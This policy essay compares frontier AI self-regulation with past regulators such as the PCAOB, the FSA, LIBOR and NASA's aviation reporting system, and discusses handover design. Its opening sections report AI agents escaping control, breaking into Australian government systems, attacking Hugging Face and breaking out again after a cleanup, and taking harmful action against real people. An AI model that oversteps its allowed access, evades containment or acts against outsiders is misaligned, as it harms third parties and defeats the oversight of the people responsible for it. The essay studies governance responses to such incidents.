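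The column for when the company knew is the most important and has the most gaps. A firm that finds a months-old failure in its records and reports it the same week has behaved well, but without the date of discovery, outsiders cannot tell it from a firm that kept quiet. In the wiki case, Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, gives a shorter period of silence than Moody (2026) does in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*. Moody thinks OpenAI knew many months before it said anything.

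The Australian case has the fullest record, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts to parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The company emailed the agency 29 days later, almost ten times the 72 hours in New York's law. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff did not see it until the next day. The government was slow too, taking nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

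Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (AP, 2026). The agent had accessed some non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, and that it now thinks partial information is better than none. That is a believable reason for a short delay. He also agreed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI could therefore probably have hidden the failure if it had wanted to.

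OpenAI then searched its records and warned more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The company said the search was costing over $500,000 a day, Information Age reported. This looks like the ten-firm example, where hidden failures build up until one leak leads an inquiry to the rest. But OpenAI did much of the searching itself and told the victims, which the NASD and the LIBOR banks had not done.

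Companies other than OpenAI also had backlogs. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluator that now has staff inside Anthropic, documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log every incident and investigate the worst.

The incidents' dates also matter for judging whether the companies' reforms are working. Every incident in the table with a known date happened before OpenAI's July 21 announcement, so the disclosures that followed through the autumn mostly revealed old failures. But OpenAI's first repairs failed. Its staff spotted a breakout and cleaned up the affected system, and two days later the agents got out again unnoticed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI shut the models down only after the attack on Hugging Face.

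METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated that attack and found that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. METR took no payment for the work. The investigation concentrated on one week in July and did not cover the incidents in the months before it or how OpenAI investigated itself. Unlike the peer reviewers who left Enron out of their review of Andersen, METR and Redwood did examine the scandal itself.

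None of the disclosures in the table came from the Frontier Model Forum, which cannot investigate its members.

Public bodies have had failures too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI that it tested had taken sustained, potentially harmful action against real people and organisations, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. The SEC's failure to catch Madoff made it a poor replacement for FINRA. The Institute's incident could likewise weaken the case for having the state run tests, although the Institute did report it itself.

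### Resignations, polls and a lawsuit

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and said that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". Days later Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. They complained about the danger of the technology and the race to build it. Past insiders tended to make narrower complaints, which are easier for an inquiry to check. For example, an NASD executive described missing price quotes in a memo.

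The companies' leaders largely agreed with them in public. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that Amodei, within days of Coxon's departure, called for slower development, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Altman added that accidents with a new technology are unavoidable and that the industry should report them openly. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the warnings irresponsible, and President Trump called them "hoaxes".

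The public seems to side with the researchers. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction, though some of the latter may object mainly to the data centres. Another poll found that 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. It is easy to agree with a proposal in a poll, however, and these results don't show how many people would vote on the issue. British Columbia's government faced an election within a year over the cost of housing, which voters felt every month, whereas Americans have only just elected a new Congress.

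On November 17, YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reported that California was suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings. OpenAI has not yet answered the complaint in court. The suit could force OpenAI to produce documents, which no industry body can do, so it may supply some of the missing dates.

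### What other governments have asked for

On September 22 the Dutch government published a joint call by 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify them.

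The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) notes that the United States and China were missing. Nearly all the leading developers are based in those two countries, so the statement is good evidence of what governments want but does little to show that any of them will regulate OpenAI or DeepSeek at home.

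A smaller group went further on paper in November. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere joined six governments and committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Google, Meta, xAI and the United States were not on the list of signatories that day. Cohere, whose chief executive had accused the big labs of forming a cartel, seems willing to accept rules from governments.

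The declaration carries no penalties, so enforcing it would take a national law. Australia, which signed the September call but was not on the November list, plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Its government is also considering compulsory incident reports, which OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome.

### The signs in December 2026

| Sign | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members can refuse an inquiry | Unclear | The forum cannot open one, so no member has had to refuse |
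| Outsiders expose failures first | Present | Hugging Face announced the attack on it before OpenAI did; Google confirmed its incidents after a newspaper asked |
| Victims hear late | Present | OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia |
| Old failures pile up | Present | OpenAI's review led it to warn more than 100 organisations |
| Reform does not hold | Unclear | OpenAI's first repair failed within two days, but the dated incidents all came before its public promises |
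| Insiders warn in public | Present | Coxon and Chughtai |
| Victims organise | Unclear | The Australian government is itself a victim and plans a law, but the others have not visibly joined forces |
| Existing law falls short | Unclear | California's suit and Australia's inquiry are still open |
| Leading firms want a regulator | Unclear | They welcome compulsory incident reports and signed the Paris declaration, which is not a bill |
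| A government commits itself | Absent in Washington, present in Australia | The White House prefers a voluntary accord |

Frontier AI bodies show four of the seven signs of a failing system, and none of the seven is clearly absent. None of the three signs that bear more directly on a state takeover is clearly present in the United States. In about half of the past cases with this combination, self-regulation survived, at least until a government changed its mind.

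How the courts treat the incidents could strongly affect whether lawmakers create a regulator. Breaking into a computer system is a crime in most countries, which makes the agents' conduct look like phone hacking, which existing law already covered. But hacking offences usually require that somebody meant to do it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in, and the government's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. If a court decides that nobody is liable when an agent acts unasked, lawmakers will have a gap in the law to fill, as they did in British Columbia. If California wins, they will have less reason to create a regulator.

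Washington's position on regulating frontier AI is unclear. Members of both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act after the July attack, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, opened an inquiry into the AI companies. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is.

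Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Austin adds that Trump threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the government's threat makes a self-regulator stricter. Here, part of the threat discourages strictness, because an industry body that organised a pause would run a bigger risk of prosecution than one that did nothing.

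The threat of government action pushes companies toward disclosure in the usual way, since the president's task force has warned them against reporting incidents late. Models of self-regulation would therefore predict quicker incident reports but no joint pause. Events in the autumn fit this fairly well. Reports came more often, and OpenAI acted alone when it stopped training its newest models in September.

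### Where the comparison is weakest

The auditors, the City and the estate agents all had a working self-regulator with staff, rules and a record of decisions. Frontier AI has only the forum and a Standards Authority that has not opened, so the first frontier AI regulator in the United States would replace the companies' own promises, and trust in those promises could collapse.

This probably helps the companies for now. Lawmakers in 1997 and 2002 could say that self-regulation had had its chance. The AI companies can answer that theirs has only started, and point to the accord's deadlines. That argument will be harder to make if an incident happens after those deadlines. Critics could also reply that the companies have been making voluntary commitments since July 2023.

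The American government is also reluctant to regulate for a different reason than governments in earlier cases. British ministers hesitated to regulate newspapers because a press regulator could threaten free speech and because they needed the papers' goodwill. The Trump administration wants the AI industry to grow as fast as possible to stay ahead of China. A scandal that embarrassed the companies would not necessarily weaken that motive, whereas Enron gave nobody in Washington a reason to want looser audits. But if an incident harmed Americans or helped a foreign rival, the same motive would become a reason to regulate the companies.

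Frontier developers also ask for rules far more openly than auditors or estate agents did. In September the heads of several of them asked the United Nations to regulate the technology. Large City groups and many lower-league football clubs also came to support a state regulator, so this is less unusual than it seems. The request was also easy to make, because the UN has no power to impose regulation. Compulsory incident reports would add little burden once the companies were publishing incidents anyway. A licence that a regulator could refuse would be a much greater burden, so a company's support for one would be better evidence of its motives.

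Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than its speeches. OpenAI halted training twice in three months, and on September 28 it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. But four of the forum's members have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, so a company that stops when it is in trouble may still refuse to commit to pausing in advance.

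The most serious difference is that there may be less time to replace a failing scheme for AI. The auditors' scheme lasted 24 years after Burton criticised it, and when it collapsed, investors lost money, but the country could pass a law and carry on. The 2026 incidents did limited damage, but Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Researchers who fear that AI could escape human control think a severe enough first failure would leave nobody able to reform anything.

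The longer lawmaking takes, the more likely it is that a severe incident will happen first. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have 20 incidents a year, each with a 1 in 200 chance of causing severe harm. If a legislature acts within six months, as Parliament did over LIBOR, the chance of a severe incident before the law is about 5%. If it takes six years, as with football, the chance is about 45%. The true rates are unknown, and more capable agents may make each incident more dangerous, which would increase the risk of slow reform.

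## What a managed handover can preserve

A new regulator can start work sooner if it takes over its predecessor's rules, staff and records instead of building its own. The replacements for the American auditors' scheme, the City of London's self-regulators and the LIBOR committee all did some of this, in different ways.

### How three handovers worked

Congress gave the PCAOB, the auditors' new regulator, 270 days to satisfy the SEC that it could do its job. According to *The First 500 Days*, a 2004 speech by a PCAOB member, the board opened in January 2003 with a handful of staff and no working telephones, in offices that Arthur Andersen had recently vacated.

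The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not write a full set of auditing standards in time. On April 16, 2003, it instead adopted five temporary rules requiring audit firms to follow the profession's standards on auditing, quality control, ethics and related subjects as they stood that day. The SEC approved the rules on April 25, one day before the deadline. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allowed it to approve initial standards without the usual procedure.

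Because the rules named a date, the AICPA's later changes to its standards would not bind auditors of public companies. The PCAOB also dropped a clause that had let the AICPA's peer review committee approve substitutes for a second partner's review at firms too small to carry one out. Those firms now had to ask the PCAOB.

However, the AICPA still controlled the text of the standards, and the PCAOB enforced them for 17 months before it could post them on its website. It did so in September 2004, after the AICPA consented, according to the PCAOB's *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site*.

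By May 2004 the PCAOB had about 190 employees and an annual budget of $103 million, about 20 times the cap on the old Public Oversight Board's budget. Its inspection team leaders were former partner-level staff of the large audit firms, with an average of 22 years of auditing experience. The old scheme's records remained useful because the board individually considered applications to register from firms that had failed a peer review. But the board refused to let the profession propose new standards and hired its own experts to write them.

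In London, the employees of the three remaining self-regulators transferred to the Financial Services Authority (FSA) during 1998, but the self-regulators' boards kept their legal authority over member firms until December 2001. In the meantime, the FSA supplied the employees' services back to the self-regulators under contract, so an inspector could be on the FSA's payroll while enforcing another body's rules. This arrangement blurred responsibility, but it gave experienced staff less reason to leave before the new law took effect.

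The British Bankers' Association handed LIBOR to a company rather than to the state. From April 2013 the association had to run the rate as a regulated firm, under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In July a committee chaired by Sarah Hogg, a member of the House of Lords, chose the stock exchange company NYSE Euronext as the new administrator. NYSE Euronext reportedly paid £1. Another exchange company, ICE, bought NYSE Euronext before the transfer, and an ICE subsidiary took over LIBOR on February 1, 2014. The FCA had therefore regulated the running of LIBOR for ten months before the administrator changed.

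| | Auditors | City of London | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical rules | Kept in full, then replaced piece by piece | Kept until December 2001, when a single handbook replaced them | Method of calculation kept, with a new code for the banks |
| Expert staff | Mostly new, with many from audit firms | Moved to the new regulator | New |
| Records | Used to vet firms and choose early inspections | Passed to the new regulator | Past rates kept |
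| Industry funding | Moved from audit firms to the companies they audit | Levy on firms continued | Fees from users |
| Pay above government scales | Possible, because the PCAOB is legally private | Possible, because the FSA was legally private | Not an issue for a private company |

Temporary rules can last a long time. The PCAOB promised to review the inherited standards one by one, but it did not adopt a full replacement for the quality-control standards until 2024. Firms therefore worked for 21 years under much the same quality-control standards as Andersen had. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to rescind parts of the replacement, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. A law that let a new regulator borrow industry rules could give those rules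 an expiry date.

### How long the successors lasted

The FSA had its full powers for just over 11 years, less than the 14 years of the two-tier system it replaced. It failed to see how weak the bank Northern Rock was before a run on the bank's deposits in 2007, and the wider banking crisis followed. The government that took office in 2010 decided to break up the FSA.

On April 1, 2013, the Bank of England took back supervision of banks' financial health, and the FCA took on supervision of firms' conduct. This split was close to the "Twin Peaks" plan Taylor had proposed in the 1990s. The two regulators divided the FSA's handbook and staff. The FCA is legally the same company that began in 1985 as the Securities and Investments Board, and it has remained in place while two systems of regulation were replaced.

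The PCAOB has survived several attempts to fold it into the SEC. President Trump's first administration proposed a merger, but Representative Bill Huizenga, who had encouraged it, admitted it had little chance in Congress, according to Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a large tax and spending bill that included a merger, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the merger provision could not go through the fast-track budget process, which is reserved for measures that are mainly about money.

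Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee expected merging the PCAOB into the SEC to save about $771 million over ten years (Bramwell 2025, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*). The SEC had asked for an extra $100 million to take on the work for a year, and its chairman said he would probably need more. The PCAOB was spending about $400 million a year, so the SEC would have had to become much more efficient or do fewer inspections.

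A second bill, introduced in June 2026, sets out a better-planned handover. Lofchie's *House Financial Services Committee Advances Bills to Restructure SEC* reports that the committee approved it by 28 votes to 23 on party lines. The bill would close the PCAOB two years after enactment, instead of one year as in the 2025 version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9329* (2026) would keep the PCAOB's rules in force as SEC rules. *Section-by-Section*, a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Ann Wagner, adds that records and agreements with foreign regulators would also carry over, along with the fees that companies pay, which the 2025 version would have ended.

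The bill would replace the separate board with an SEC official and transfer control of the budget to the SEC. It went onto the House calendar on September 3 and will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

A government can also weaken a regulator without closing it. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members to the PCAOB's board. It also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, the chairman's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, according to Atkins (2026), in *Testimony Before the U.S. House Financial Services Committee*. Atkins, who chairs the SEC, presented the cuts as a saving for the companies that fund the PCAOB. In August, Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported that the PCAOB was about to close its investor advocate's office. Rules and records have proved easier to preserve than high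 pay and independence, because the supervising agency can reduce the latter two in a single budget.

### Reports that firms make in confidence

Members' frank accounts of their own mistakes are the hardest thing for a self-regulator to hand over. A company may tell an industry body about a near miss because that body cannot fine it. If such reports go to a regulator that can, the company may stop making them.

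American aviation found a way around this problem. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet descending towards Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

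The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many in the industry doubted that pilots would admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the space agency, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports, and NASA began doing so in April 1976.

A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System on a form with a strip for a name and telephone number, so that analysts can call with questions. The analysts then date-stamp the strip, send it back, and remove anything else in the report that could identify the pilot. They pass urgent hazards to the FAA without names. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which the programme does not cover.

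The stamped strip also protects the pilot if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way. The agency can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot acted inadvertently, reported within ten days, and had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Researchers cannot use them to estimate how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report, but the reports are a good way to learn that a kind of mistake happens at all.

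In a second kind of programme, the regulator helps review employees' reports. Many airlines have agreements that send these reports to a committee of three people, one each from the FAA, the airline and usually the union. If all three accept a report, the employee gets retraining or some other remedy instead of a penalty. This depends on trust in the employer as well as in the FAA. The pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union disagreed about when the company could discipline pilots who reported.

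Courts can undermine these promises. After a Comair flight crashed in Kentucky in 2006, victims' families asked for the airline's safety reports, and a federal judge refused to treat the reports as privileged. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had feared similar requests from investors and put off its inquiries for years. Sarbanes-Oxley protected the institute's successor, the PCAOB, by keeping its inspection and investigation files out of civil lawsuits. The 2026 bill would repeal the section containing this protection, and its short replacement clauses on inspections and discipline do not include it. The SEC would probably have to rely on its general rules about confidential information.

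Protection from fines also gives companies a financial reason to report incidents. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent broke into another firm's server, and there is a 10% chance that anyone else will find out. If the fine is $10 million whether the company reports the break-in or someone else discovers it, staying silent costs an expected $1 million and reporting costs $10 million. A regulator could waive the fine for companies that report. Or it could fine them $2 million and fine companies that conceal a break-in $30 million, in which case staying silent would cost an expected $3 million. The Australian breach, which the government might never have found by itself, suggests that the chance of discovery is low for some AI incidents.

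Aviation's reporting method needs to change to suit AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but removing a company's name from a report does little to hide the company when the Frontier Model Forum has six members. AI developers would have to rely on a legal bar against using the reports for punishment or releasing them in lawsuits, rather than on anonymity.

Pilots also report mostly on themselves, whereas AI incidents often harm people outside the company who need to know. Aviation's confidential programmes exclude accidents, and an AI law could likewise exclude any incident that harmed outsiders. Companies would have to report those incidents promptly, while near misses and newly found weaknesses could stay confidential. The Frontier Model Forum wants a similar separation.

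### How much power a private successor can hold

If Congress wants a successor that stays private, like FINRA, the courts limit how much power it can have. A private body may help the government regulate only if it works under an agency that has real authority over it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two cases about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers help set wages and hours for their competitors, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". In 1940 it upheld a later version in which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

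The Court repeated the point in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company calculated figures that the telecommunications regulator used to set companies' contributions to a fund. The Court accepted this because nothing the company recommended took effect without the regulator's approval, "regardless of how freely given". A body that writes technical standards for AI should therefore be fairly safe from a similar legal challenge if an agency has to approve the standards.

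Whether a private body can keep the power to punish is less settled, and a dispute over horse racing may decide it. In 2020 Congress set up the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or modify them, copying the SEC's powers over FINRA. Three appeals courts have since accepted the rule-making part, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

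In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement part. The Authority can investigate, fine and sue without asking the FTC, and a penalty generally applies while the trainer appeals. The court thought a review at the end came too late, partly because a trainer might settle first. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission first. The federal government and the losing parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to step in, and their requests were still pending in September 2026. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold in the meantime.

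FINRA has had a milder version of the same trouble. In 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case (Frazier 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*). FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion article by a lobbyist who favours a FINRA-style body for AI.

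Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a private body may be unconstitutional if the agency controls it loosely, but that tight control adds the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He would split the work among several private testing bodies, each under an agency that already knows its subject, and leave fines and bans to the government. Dividing the work would make each body easier to defend in court, but a model that is dangerous for several reasons would need several approvals.

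Another objection would rule out even a closely supervised body. The Constitution requires people who exercise significant federal power to be appointed as officers of the United States, usually by the president with the Senate's consent. FINRA's staff are not appointed this way, so Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI regulator modelled on it would be too. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the argument in a court brief. FINRA is still operating, so for now this is a legal risk rather than current law.

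Congress cannot avoid these rules just by calling a body private. The Supreme Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because the government had created it, controlled its board and set its goals. Courts might apply the rules on federal officers to an AI body if officials appointed most of its board, but the rule about private bodies would apply if the industry elected most of it.

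Independence from the president has also become harder to secure. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of agencies with executive power without giving a reason, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026). The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Jones Day (2026) notes that the ruling did not directly settle whether lower-ranking officers and civil servants keep their protection.

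Thomas therefore proposes making a private body's board independent by giving its members terms longer than four years and letting only the board remove them. But the Fifth Circuit cited the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors when explaining why the SEC had stronger control over FINRA than the FTC had over horse racing. Thomas's supervisor would lack that power, although it could enforce the rules itself, which the court also counted in the SEC's favour. Protecting board members from outside removal could thus help a developer challenge the body's penalties.

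Competition law is less puzzling, because the Supreme Court has fairly clearly tied a self-regulator's antitrust protection to agency oversight. In 1963 it let Harold Silver, a Texas dealer, sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to his firms without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, so antitrust law applied. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust challenge because the SEC could approve or change them. A private AI body would therefore be most exposed to antitrust suits before any agency supervised it, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would begin without such supervision.

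### What AI developers could write down now

Many parts of a handover need no new law. The AI companies could agree on them while they set up the Standards Authority and hire the auditors they promised the White House.

| Subject | What to agree now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | One format, with the dates when an incident happened, when the company knew and when it told those affected | Most of the 2026 disclosures lack the date when the company knew |
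| Technical rules | Dated versions, with permission for any successor to publish and change them | The PCAOB had to wait for the AICPA's consent |
| Evaluators' contracts | A right to move to a successor with the same pay and seniority | London's regulators kept experienced staff through a long wait |
| Shared warnings | Consent to pass them to a regulator that cannot use them to impose fines | The forum's members may now use them only for listed safety and security purposes |

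The last item would probably require amending the forum's 2025 agreement. Without that change, a regulator could receive the forum's published guidance but none of the warnings that explain it.

Pay is the biggest obstacle to moving staff. The main pay scale at ordinary federal agencies stops just below $200,000 a year, about a fifth of the $1 million that Thomas thinks a good AI engineer earns. Congress avoided this problem for auditors by giving the PCAOB the legal form of a private company. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory.

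The ARI blueprint also plans a handover, but in the opposite direction. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Accredited private verifiers could later share it, but only in subjects where a named official had certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough good verifiers. The government would always do some examinations itself, so that it could check the verifiers' results and step back in. A self-regulator could accept the same condition from the start by having a few government examiners on every team.

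Only Congress can create backstop powers, but it could do so before agreeing on a full regulator. A short law could name the agency in charge and let it use industry standards until it had written its own, as the PCAOB did. The law could also set the conditions that would bring the agency's powers into force, such as a company withholding documents from an assessor for 60 days or taking more than 72 hours to tell a victim about a break-in.

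It matters who decides when a regulator's powers take effect. British ministers never brought into force the costs rule that Parliament passed to push newspapers into a recognised self-regulator. A safer design would start the powers automatically on a fixed date unless Congress voted to stop them. The powers could also end automatically. The ARI plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review but also give the companies a date to wait for.

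### Whether planning a handover delays the law

Critics of voluntary schemes have good reason to suspect that a handover plan would become another excuse for delay. The accountants offered their peer review scheme in 1977 as an alternative to a law, and it lasted a generation. Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulator until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner article, 45 years after it first allowed such bodies for dealers outside the exchanges. AI companies could say that a transition was already under way, and lawmakers who wanted to avoid a hard vote might agree.

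The delay would come mainly from the promise that private rules were working, not from the preparation. Agreeing on an incident format takes none of Congress's time and could save time later. The SAFE AI Act draft would put off most of its measures until 18 months after enactment, whereas the PCAOB had binding standards within nine months because it could borrow existing ones.

Preparation may even make a self-regulator stricter. In Van Koten and Ortmann's game, the self-regulator had to check 67% of bad reports when a government investigation cost 40. If good records and trained staff cut that cost to 20, the same formulas give 83%.

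The companies have little incentive to prepare well, because a good plan makes them easier to replace. They might keep their records in incompatible formats or never change the contracts. The White House task force could ask for the common incident format when the companies' internal standards are due on January 31. A refusal would suggest that a company is unwilling to prepare for a handover.
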